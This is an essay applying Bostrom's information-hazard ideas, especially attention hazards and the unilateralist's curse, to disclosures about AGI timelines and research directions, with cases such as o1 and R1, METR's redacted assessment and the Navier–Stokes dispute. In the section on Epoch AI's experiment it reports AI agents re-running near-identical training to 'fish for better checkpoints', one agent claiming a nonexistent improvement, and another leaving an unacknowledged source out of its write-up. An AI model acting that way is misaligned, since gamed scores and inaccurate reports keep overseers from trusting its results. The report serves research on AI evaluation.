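# Attention Hazards and the Unilateralist's Curse in Disclosing Insights About AGI

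## What an information hazard is and what can be disclosed about AGI

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the standard definition in 2011, and people who study the dangers of new technology use it when they argue about what scientists should publish. One such technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A researcher at an AI company might expect AGI within two years, largely because of a training method that the company has tried but not published. The researcher could tell a friend, a journalist, a government or nobody, and could share the expected date, the method or both.

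A timeline claim is a statement, public or private, about how soon AGI will arrive, such as a researcher's prediction that it is two years away. A direction claim is a statement that a particular line of research is likely to bring AGI closer, such as the same researcher saying that a certain training method will lead to it. It is hard to make one claim without hinting at the other. Anyone who hears "two years" will ask why, and an honest answer would reveal the method. Even the date alone hints at the method when listeners know what the researcher works on.

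### What the date is a date for

Few people agree on what AGI is, as Scientific American observed in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, so a claim about when it will arrive is vague unless it defines the term. The definition above is close to that of Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, who requires the full range of human cognition, not just high scores on narrow tests. As a test, Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Few well-educated adults would pass that test, but *A Definition of AGI*, a paper by a large group of academics, requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it measures using a psychological theory of human abilities.

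Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, distinguishes two kinds of AGI. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while full AGI can do everything human minds have done, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came in 2028, the same forecaster could truthfully date "AGI" to 2028 or to 2034, depending on which kind they meant.

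The gap between forecasters is even wider. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define what would count as AGI, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The panel's median date for AGI is 2050.

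Some of those twenty-three years must come from the definition, since LEAP's includes a price as well as a standard of skill, and some may come from the choice of forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. If a researcher says "two years" without saying what will arrive by then, listeners have to supply their own definition and assumptions, and an investor will supply different ones from a legislator.

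### Bostrom's definition and its two limits

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, and calling something a hazard does not mean that it will cause harm. The paper catalogues more than thirty types, with examples ranging from the genome of a lethal virus to film spoilers, but does not try to establish how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

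Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. The exclusion is awkward for AGI, since a company that is told AGI is near, believes it and cuts its safety tests short does the same damage whether the claim is true or false. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". No such machine came soon, so on Bostrom's definition the prediction was not an information hazard, whatever money or effort it may have drawn.

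Nobody can know in advance whether "AGI within two years" is true. The researcher can vouch only that they believe it and that their method gave particular results. Those statements are true now, so they can be information hazards even if the date turns out to be wrong.

Recent timeline claims have tended to be partly right. Todd scored company leaders as a little too optimistic, though a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The *State of AI Report* graded its own ten predictions from the year before and counted two right, five partly right and three wrong. Truth does affect what can be done after a disclosure. Critics can refute a false claim, and a company that sped up because of it may slow down again. If the disclosure is a training method that works, refutation isn't possible, and every rival that tries the method will find that it works.

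The definition is also limited because a risk of harm is not by itself a reason to withhold information. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. Where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group prefers the phrase "potential information hazard", to avoid labelling all of biology an information hazard. By that standard, "AI research" is too broad to count. An unpublished training method is a better candidate, because one can say who would use it and how.

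Even then, publishing may be the right course. Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response is "no response", which means carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. Information may be so beneficial that, even counting every hazard, society gathers and spreads too little of it, and ignorance is also dangerous. When a response is needed, censorship is one of several options. People can do less of the risky research, choose a better setting for what they say, or say more if the danger comes from incomplete information. Bostrom also cautions that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

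That caution applies to a company's secrets, because leaking them can put different parties at risk. Bostrom distinguishes a competitiveness hazard, in which information strengthens a competitor at one's own expense, from a development hazard, in which progress in a field gives people capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing. If the researcher's method leaks, the employer loses part of its lead. Whether anyone else is harmed depends on what competitors then build and how carefully they build it. A company lawyer and a colleague who worries about human extinction may agree that the method must stay secret, but for entirely different reasons.

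### A date, a direction, a demonstration, a recipe

Bostrom also sorts information hazards by how the information is conveyed. Specific data can be dangerous, and so can a general idea without the details. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the danger of pointing to something already public. For AGI, it helps to sort disclosures by how much they give the listener, and the researcher in the example has four disclosures to choose from.

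| Disclosure | What the researcher might say | Who usually holds it | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | "I expect AGI within two years" | Company staff, outside evaluators, forecasters, academics | Almost anyone: governments, investors, rival companies, the public |
| A promising direction | "Training of this kind will get us there" | Company staff, academics | Rival companies, investors choosing between them, governments that fund research |
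| A demonstration | "We tried it and it worked" | Company staff, evaluators with inside access, academics at small scale | Rival companies and the investors behind them |
| A full recipe | The code, the data and the settings | The team that developed it, and academics for smaller systems | Companies and states with enough computing power |

Bostrom's clearest examples are about nuclear weapons. A blueprint for a bomb is a recipe, but a well-prepared developer may need only a direction, such as the idea of using fission in a bomb, because they can work out the details.

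A demonstration can help a rival even if it contains no instructions, because it shows that the thing is possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that trying a certain method would cost a rival $100 million, that success would bring in $300 million, and that the rival gives the method a one in five chance of working. The expected return is 0.2 × $300 million, or $60 million, so the rival doesn't try it. Then the rival hears that the researcher's company has made the method work. It raises its estimate to nine in ten, which raises the expected return to $270 million, and it starts the project despite having learned nothing about how to make the method work. In this example, disclosing only the research direction would have changed nothing, because the rival had already considered the method and rejected it.

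The expected date of AGI reveals no technique, but it is useful to the widest audience, including legislators, pension funds and students choosing a degree. As disclosures get more technical, fewer people can use them, and those who can are mostly other developers. This might support a rough presumption in favour of disclosing dates, since they also reach people who would prepare for AGI or regulate it. But safety researchers outside the company may need the method to find its faults, and a government that believes the date may respond by starting its own AGI programme.

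The holders of this information differ in what they are free to share. Forecasters work largely from public evidence, and their job is to publish dates. Academics build careers on publishing directions and demonstrations, usually with far less computing power than a large company has. Company staff can hold all four kinds of information, but they typically sign agreements not to share them. Outside evaluators may see more than anyone else who does not work for the company, but on terms the company has helped to set.

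### What is public in late 2026

Leaders in the field now openly predict when AGI will arrive. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, its parent company. In a note to staff, he said he believed AGI was close at hand (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected it in two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." According to the newspaper's profile of him, his estimate earlier in the year was three to five years, but Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon'* that other outlets give different earlier figures, so how far Hassabis has moved is in dispute.

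Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% in the interview that The Decoder described. His date is if anything a little earlier than Hassabis's, but his bar is also lower, and the two may well agree about what is coming. A rival could not learn what to build from a date or a percentage.

The evidence behind such dates is much harder to find. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent part of the autumn examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

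The terms of access let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Some of this material was hard to describe without revealing it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it was allowed to say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them.

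So Anthropic published its conclusion about pace but withheld most of the best evidence for it. This is roughly what the presumption in favour of disclosing dates would recommend. Someone worried about a race to AGI could accept Anthropic's stated reason, but a company protecting its lead would do the same thing, and an outsider cannot tell which motive is behind it.

Much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible readings, and researchers at METR and at Anthropic were both very unsure how to put it together. Other people cannot help them interpret evidence they cannot see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report and other unpublished data. Its reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already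 crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public version could not have checked that judgement. Mowshowitz writes that the published assessment still moved many people towards shorter timelines.

The researcher with the two-year date would therefore be repeating, give or take a year, what Hassabis has told a newspaper, but the method would be new information. Before disclosing either one, the researcher has to ask whether somebody who hears it will do something more dangerous, or do it sooner, than they would have done anyway. The researcher also has to ask who should decide. Several colleagues probably know the same method, and each of them can release it without the others' consent. When well-meaning people judge separately whether to act, they tend to act too often, a pattern that Bostrom and others call the unilateralist's curse.

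## Attention hazard: harm from pointing to an idea that is already known

Suppose a small university group published the researcher's training method three years ago, but hardly anyone read the paper. The company has since found that the method works on a large scale. If the researcher advises a friend at a rival company to read the paper, the rival may reach AGI sooner, even though the paper was already public. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard: merely drawing attention to potent ideas or data can increase risk, even when they are already "known". Bostrom's quotation marks are apt, since a method in an unread paper is known in a much weaker sense than one that every laboratory has tried.

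Pointing to a known idea can cause harm because someone who wants to do damage has too many options to investigate them all, so anything that singles out the most potent ones saves them work. Bostrom gives the example of defence against biological attack. If a country's experts talk mostly about viruses, an attacker may infer that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better the experts are at finding the country's worst weaknesses, the more their conclusions help the attacker.

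A pointer can shorten a search by giving evidence, as when the researcher, who has seen the results, recommends the old paper. It can also work without evidence by making the idea more salient, so that it comes to mind more readily when someone is choosing what to pursue. A journalist who mentions a method every week may not know whether it works, but a research manager who keeps hearing about it is more likely to fund a test. This is why Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to assume that discussing an idea that is already public can do no further harm.

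### Six ways to convey something dangerous

Bostrom lists attention as one of six modes in which information can carry risk. The company's code, with its data and settings, would be a data hazard if it leaked, because a rival could run it. The suggestion "let the model learn from its own corrected mistakes" would be an idea hazard if it reached a rival who had never thought of it and could work out the rest. It would be an attention hazard if it reached a rival who had read about the method and moved on. Whether a remark is an idea hazard or an attention hazard therefore depends on what the listener already knew, and one public talk can be both if its listeners differ in what they knew.

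Bostrom thinks people easily overlook attention hazards and the three remaining modes. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, including unwritten processes and ways of organising. A rival might notice that the leading company gives most of its computing power to one small team, and do the same. A signaling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person who does it. Bostrom observes that serious academics may protect their reputations by avoiding subjects that attract crackpots, which deprives society of their work. An economist who privately expects AGI soon might keep quiet for that reason. An evocation hazard comes from how information is presented. A vivid story in which a hostile state builds AGI first could frighten a minister into starting a crash programme, even if a dry table with the same forecast would not.

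### Harm without an enemy

Bostrom explains attention hazards using an adversary who is searching for a way to do harm. The people most likely to act on a direction claim about AGI are companies that want customers and academics who want results. They need not intend harm, so competitiveness hazards and development hazards, which don't require malice, fit them better. Bostrom's example of a competitiveness hazard is a job applicant who loses out because a rival knew more.

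The atomic bomb is Bostrom's example of a development hazard, where progress itself causes the harm. Many physicists had entered their profession for the joy of discovery, and after Hiroshima and Nagasaki they found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths. Many had joined the bomb project because they feared that Hitler would get the weapon first, a fear that was reasonable at the time but proved unfounded.

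The harm from pointing to an idea is harder to control when people can cause it without meaning to. Few people want to release a virus, so a biologist who speaks carelessly may happen to have no listeners who would misuse the information. But nearly every well-funded AI developer would act on a credible tip about AGI, and screening listeners for bad intentions wouldn't help because those with good intentions would pursue the same project.

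Bostrom also explains how a leader can harm itself by discovering things quickly. If a country far ahead in military technology can keep its secrets for only about one generation of weapons, introducing new generations faster leaves its lead unchanged and brings both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive. It might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. A leading AI company would be in a similar position if rivals always learned the direction of its latest work within months, although a company that has to keep raising money is less free to slow down than a state with no serious enemies.

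The same pointer shortens the search for people trying to make AI safe, who also have more possible systems to study than they have time for and would like to know which kind will matter. Convergence Analysis notes that the audience matters. A direction claim might therefore do good if it were shared with a few safety researchers and stayed private, even if the same claim would do damage at a conference.

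### How much time a pointer saves

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 possible research directions, exactly one leads to AGI, and all look equally likely. A lab tests one a month and recognises the right one when it tests it, so the average wait is (1 + 100) / 2, or 50.5 months. Now someone credible says that the answer lies in a particular set of ten. The lab tests those first, and the average wait falls to (1 + 10) / 2, or 5.5 months. By narrowing the search, the speaker has saved the lab 45 months on average without saying which of the ten is right or how to make it work.

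A less reliable speaker saves the lab less time. If the set is wrong, the lab wastes ten months on it and then needs an average of 45.5 more to search the other 90 directions, for a total of 55.5. If the set contains the answer with probability *p*, the expected wait in months is 5.5*p* + 55.5(1 − *p*) = 55.5 − 50*p*. A speaker who is right 80% of the time cuts the wait to 15.5 months. One who picks ten directions at random is right 10% of the time, which leaves the wait at 50.5 months, the same as with no pointer.

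| Situation | Average wait without the pointer | Average wait with it |
|---|---|---|
| One lab, fully reliable pointer | 50.5 months | 5.5 months |
| One lab, pointer right 80% of the time | 50.5 months | 15.5 months |
| One lab that tests ten directions a month, reliable pointer | 5.5 months | 1 month |
| Four labs searching separately, reliable pointer, wait until one succeeds | 20.5 months | 2.5 months |
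| A lab already testing the right direction | 1 month | 1 month |

A pointer saves a lab that can test ten directions at once only four and a half months, because the lab would soon have tried everything anyway. As AI agents make experiments quicker to run, such a pointer should become less valuable. Competition also reduces its value. Four labs that search separately, each in its own random order, find the answer in 20.5 months on average, so a public pointer brings the first success forward by 18 months rather than 45.

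A pointer saves almost no time for a rival already working on the right direction, but it can still speed up the others. Suppose one of the four labs is about to succeed and the other three are searching at random. A public pointer won't change the date of the first success, but the other three will succeed after about five months instead of about fifty, so the leader will have a much shorter lead.

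"Already known" is therefore a matter of degree. The hazard depends on how much more effort listeners would put into an idea after hearing the claim. That increase is large for a paper nobody has read. It may also be large for a famous idea that everyone has dismissed, and it is small for one that every lab is already paying to test. It can also change while the idea stays the same. Convergence Analysis suggests that some of the nuclear physics behind the bomb would have been almost purely beneficial if certain other discoveries had not followed. Similarly, a training method that was useless when it was published may become powerful once computers are fast enough, and reminding people of it is dangerous only after that.

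The example leaves out the difficulty of carrying out an idea. Real labs sometimes test the right direction badly, get a poor result and abandon it. A credible pointer to that direction therefore also gives them a reason to keep going after the first failures.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

In September 2024 OpenAI made a direction claim and backed it with a demonstration. It announced o1, a language model trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, and said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On a difficult American mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o.

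OpenAI withheld o1's training algorithm, data, reward calculations and size. It also showed users only a summary of the model's raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals already knew both main ingredients. Researchers had shown in 2022 that language models answer better when they reason step by step, and reinforcement learning was older still. Rivals learned from o1 that the combination worked and kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power.

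DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of a similar model that November. In January 2025, four months after o1, it released the full model, R1, with downloadable weights and a paper explaining the training. In that paper, DeepSeek's researchers credited the o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of thought. They said that how to do this well was still an open question, and they used o1 as the standard to match. They reported failed attempts to reward individual steps of reasoning and to search through branching lines of reasoning. They succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding the model mainly for correct final answers. In an early version called R1-Zero, this raised the score on the same mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71%.

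So o1 gave DeepSeek a target, and perhaps the confidence to continue after two approaches had failed. It probably did not give DeepSeek the direction. The researchers did not write that they would otherwise have worked on something else, and in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement, they had published the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1. In terms of the search example, DeepSeek was already testing directions close to the right one, so the pointer would have saved it months at most.

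There is also a dispute about whether DeepSeek got more from OpenAI than a pointer to an idea. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later acknowledged that web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not included them on purpose. To the extent that those answers helped, DeepSeek built R1 quickly because of leaked data, not because OpenAI had drawn attention to the idea.

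### Epoch AI's experiment

We can't observe how DeepSeek would have done without o1, but experimenters can give a method to some researchers and withhold it from others. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment close to this, though it was designed to test whether AI agents can do original research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen.

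The human technique is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), and it first appeared in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). A model learning to write code by reinforcement learning usually gets a single number for each attempt, such as 1 if the program works and 0 if it fails. The number doesn't show which part of the program was wrong. The computer often produces an error message that would help, but standard methods don't use it. SDPO uses the message by having the model act as its own teacher. The model can judge its attempt better with the message in view, and training moves it towards that better judgement word by word. Someone could hint at this technique in one sentence by suggesting that models should learn from error messages as well as from scores.

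Epoch AI gave two agents, one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU hours each and no internet access. Each agent had to come up with a new technique, implement it, analyse the results and try again until it succeeded or gave up. Epoch AI then measured how much each technique improved on a strong existing baseline, as a share of SDPO's improvement.

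Sol reached 35% on a generous reading, but its technique made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains that fell outside the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

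While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all with a technique derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several bad results and gave up. Neither matched the original SDPO, and nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

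The results suggest a limit to how much a hint can help agents like these. If a model can't match the paper's result even when given the whole paper, one sentence about error messages would presumably help it less. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as does having them. The limit may not apply to a rival company, whose engineers could spend months and far more computing power on the same hint.

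The gap between the older and newer models is a poor measure of how much knowing SDPO helps, because the newer ones may be better at research. The instructions also asked for a novel technique, so a model that recognised SDPO might have disguised it or tried something else. Comparing Fable 5 with and without the paper avoids the first problem, but it covers only one model and one method, and SDPO might be unusually hard to reproduce or to think of.

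The experiment is also closer to a test of idea hazards than of attention hazards, because Sol and Fable 5 had never encountered SDPO. To test attention hazards, Epoch AI could take a model that had read the SDPO paper among thousands of others and tell it only that this line of work was promising. Fable 5.1, which was not told this, would be a natural comparison. It had the right idea and tried it, but then dropped it. It might have continued if a credible source had told it at that point that the idea was promising.

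### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute in mathematics in September 2026 was about whether news of a rival's research direction had influenced one of the largest searches ever run with AI. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

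Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been doing similar work. On 15 August they had obtained a breakdown, also with a smooth outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They were still making their proof readable to others when rumours about it began to spread.

Both sides agree that the rumours had an effect. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems because it heard on 1 September that two had been solved, and because the model's performance had recently jumped. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too," as quoted in Mills's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The successful group had about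 10,000 agents, took some 88 hours and cost millions of dollars.

They disagree about whether OpenAI also learned which direction to take. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI already had a team on the problem and turned to "forcing", the use of an outside force, when it heard of the pair's work. Scientific American describes forcing as an often-ignored piece of the problem. "Almost nobody else I know of was working on it," Buckmaster wrote in a statement quoted by Live Science. The pair had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether that material had played a part, but did not claim to know that it had.

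OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It said it had given separate groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without the force. It said Navier–Stokes became the priority because the agents had unexpectedly solved a version of an Euler problem with no outside force, which the pair had not solved. Scientific American reported that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics team, said the model had done this by totally different means from the pair's. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reported that he also said nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. OpenAI conceded that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

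Forcing was already in the open literature. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose papers OpenAI cites. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found those papers without help. If Buckmaster is right, news of the pair's work drew OpenAI's attention to a published approach that almost everyone had neglected, which is the kind of influence Bostrom's concept describes.

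The search example makes OpenAI's account plausible. The official problem has only four versions, and a company that can try all of them at once doesn't need a tip about which to choose. But OpenAI's staff also moved agents between problems and passed the most useful findings from one group to another, and a tip about forcing could have influenced those decisions. The agents' logs might show whether it did. TNW lists the release of those logs among the things that would settle the matter, along with which OpenAI products the pair used and whether the company could train on that data.

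Bostrom counts only true information as a hazard, which fits poorly with the undisputed part of the story. The rumour was wrong about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved an Euler problem and not a Millennium one, yet it prompted a search that succeeded. The rumour may not have saved much time, since a company with a much stronger model would probably have tried that model on famous problems within weeks. Nobody thinks the proof itself is dangerous. The harm was competitive, and it fell on Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had hoped to go on from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves.

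### When hiding an idea advertises it

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. His example is *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom considers it a rather dull book, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

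People remember the ban on *Spycatcher* because it failed. A book that a government suppressed successfully would not be famous, so the case doesn't show how often secrecy backfires. The ban was also public, and much of the book's sales came from the publicity. A company can stop publishing on a subject without announcing it, although rivals who follow its papers may notice the gap, as foreign physicists could when American journals stopped printing work on nuclear fission in the early 1940s.

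How much a rival can learn from a gap in a company's publications depends on what the company usually publishes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has 100 lines of research, of which ten are promising. It publishes on 90% of the unpromising lines but only 20% of the promising ones, so it is silent about nine unpromising lines and eight promising ones. A rival that knows what the company works on, perhaps from former employees or job advertisements, can identify those 17 lines. Nearly half of them are promising, compared with one in ten overall. If the company instead published on 20% of both kinds, it would be silent about 80 lines, of which eight would be promising. That is again one in ten, so the rival could not use the company's silence to identify promising lines.

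Secrecy is therefore safest when it is routine, but routine secrecy also keeps harmless and useful results from everyone else, including safety researchers. Selective secrecy withholds fewer of these results, but it reveals that the developer considers the withheld information sensitive. When Anthropic explained that it had redacted information from METR's assessment because the information could accelerate other developers, rivals learned that Anthropic had such information. They learned little about where to look, since the redacted evidence concerned the company's research as a whole.

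The researcher with the three-year-old paper could give away more by refusing to discuss a paper. If the friend at the rival company asks about ten recent papers and the researcher talks freely about all but one, the friend will know which one to read.

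## Whether saying that AGI is near makes its arrival faster or more dangerous

The researcher's two-year date contains no technique, so it cannot tell a rival where to search. It could still change how much money and how many people go into the search. Some people who fear AGI have kept their timelines private for this reason. Their case for silence rests on five premises:

1. The audience does not already believe that AGI is near.
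2. The audience will believe this speaker.
3. Believing it will change what the audience does.
4. On balance, the change will speed up development or make developers less careful.
5. That harm will be greater than the gain in preparation, regulation and safety work.

The argument works only if all five premises hold for the same audience. If each had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all five would hold about 17% of the time. A 17% chance of hastening a catastrophe may be reason enough to keep quiet. But silence is also dangerous if people would have acted well on a warning, and which risk is greater depends on the audience.

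### Who does not already believe it

People who have worried about AI for years mostly don't need another forecast. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, told them to stop discussing when AGI will arrive, because they had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and too close. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. In the comments, Benjamin Todd replied that most of the wider world was unaware of the arguments for short timelines. Another commenter, tlevin, added that most of the people who might take the most important actions did not share the belief or had not absorbed it.

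That was in April 2025, and such claims now spread quickly. On 8 September 2026, the news site Axios reported a warning from three Anthropic researchers that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Two days later, the Chinese news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report of the warning, which Cowhig (2026) translated. A government that follows the news has heard that AGI may be close.

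In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, simeon_c (2022) advised people who expected AGI before 2030 to avoid publicising its risks, because doing so might lead governments to join the race. He added that this advice held only while governments knew little about AGI, and that once they were discussing it, talking about the risk of accidents was probably a good strategy.

However, people who have heard a claim don't necessarily believe it. The LEAP panel's members have certainly heard that AGI may be two years away, but their median forecast for its arrival is still 2050. For audiences like these, the case for silence depends on whether hearing it from one more person would change their minds.

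### Whose word would change their minds

Listeners discount company leaders' predictions of when AGI will arrive because a company that is raising money gains from sounding close to success. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within two years, and that a chief executive would predict it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. After hearing the prediction, the investor should raise the estimate to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 14%. A researcher with nothing to sell might make the same prediction with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. Hearing it from the researcher instead should raise the investor's estimate from 10% to 40%.

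Silence therefore matters more for a well-placed insider than for a student repeating what everybody says online. But the insider's credibility would also make their warning more useful to a regulator.

Published measurements of AI progress can persuade people that AGI is near. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on 170 tasks in software and research engineering. They also estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019.

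A month of human work is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's horizon. Horizons would reach that length after six and a half doublings, around the end of 2028, about three years and eight months after o3's release in April 2025. The researchers' range, from mid-2028 to mid-2031, allows for uncertainty in the trend. They did not predict AGI, and they warned that models did worse on messier tasks and that horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% reliability. Even so, a sceptic can check a timeline claim like this one.

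### Investors

In a comment on Elmore's post, titotal asked why people concerned with safety would want to convince the public that timelines are short. Titotal argued that an investor who believed this but didn't worry about human extinction would "rush to invest briefcases full of cash", making timelines shorter and more dangerous.

Ben West replied as the corresponding author of a paper that Elmore was perhaps alluding to. West had worried about the same thing before publication but did not feel that the fears had come true. West didn't name the paper, but it was probably the time-horizon study. West is joint first author of that study, although the version that includes o3 lists Thomas Kwa as corresponding author.

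West concluded that getting people to take short timelines seriously was very close to getting them to care about the risk. In West's experience, few people sincerely expect AI companies to become capable of imposing a global totalitarian state within five years and are untroubled by it. West added that investors who say timelines are short usually mean that AI companies' revenue will grow a hundredfold, and that venture capitalists who believe this tend to back start-ups that build products on existing models, because nearly all venture funds are too small to invest in the big laboratories.

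West's testimony is useful because West had expected harm and looked for it. But it is one person's impression, formed less than a month after the paper came out, and West would naturally wish not to have done damage. West pointed out that the people who make contact are a selected group. Masayoshi Son, who heads the Japanese investment company SoftBank, probably thinks his own information is better than anything West could publish. West took some comfort from this, since an investor who ignores a paper can't do harm because of it. Money for start-ups also reaches the laboratories, because a start-up that builds on a laboratory's model pays to use it.

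Anyone can buy listed shares, even with a small fund, and West noticed no rise in the share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. West could easily have missed a real effect, though. Nvidia was then worth nearly $3 trillion, so a rise of 0.1% would have added almost $3 billion to its value, but its share price often moves by 2% in a day for other reasons. A few weeks later, news about tariffs moved it by more than 18% in a day.

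Leopold Aschenbrenner's career gives some support to titotal's view. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and discussed its dangers at length. He then started an investment fund of the same name, which had raised more than $1.5 billion by the summer of 2025. Its backers had taken short timelines seriously and responded by investing. The effect on AI development was probably small, because the fund mostly traded listed shares, which helps companies raise money only indirectly, and the largest technology companies were spending over $300 billion that year on data centres and equipment.

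### Researchers and founders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has studied the dangers of AGI for longer than almost any other organisation. People around it have argued about whether to discuss when AGI might be built. In 2021 a former MIRI researcher recalled that others had discouraged a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, because they feared that serious discussion of the subject in their circle would bring AI sooner.

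One reader of this account asked whether anybody would defend such a view, since public talk about timelines seemed unlikely to have a noticeable effect and would help safety researchers understand their own problem. Another reader partly defended it, arguing that talk of short timelines had some influence on research into scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers give them more data and computing power. According to this reader, that research helped persuade OpenAI to build much larger models, which sped up progress by a decent amount. The mechanism was at least plausible because many people at leading laboratories read the same websites. This reader had thought hard about the trade-off and still considered public discussion worthwhile.

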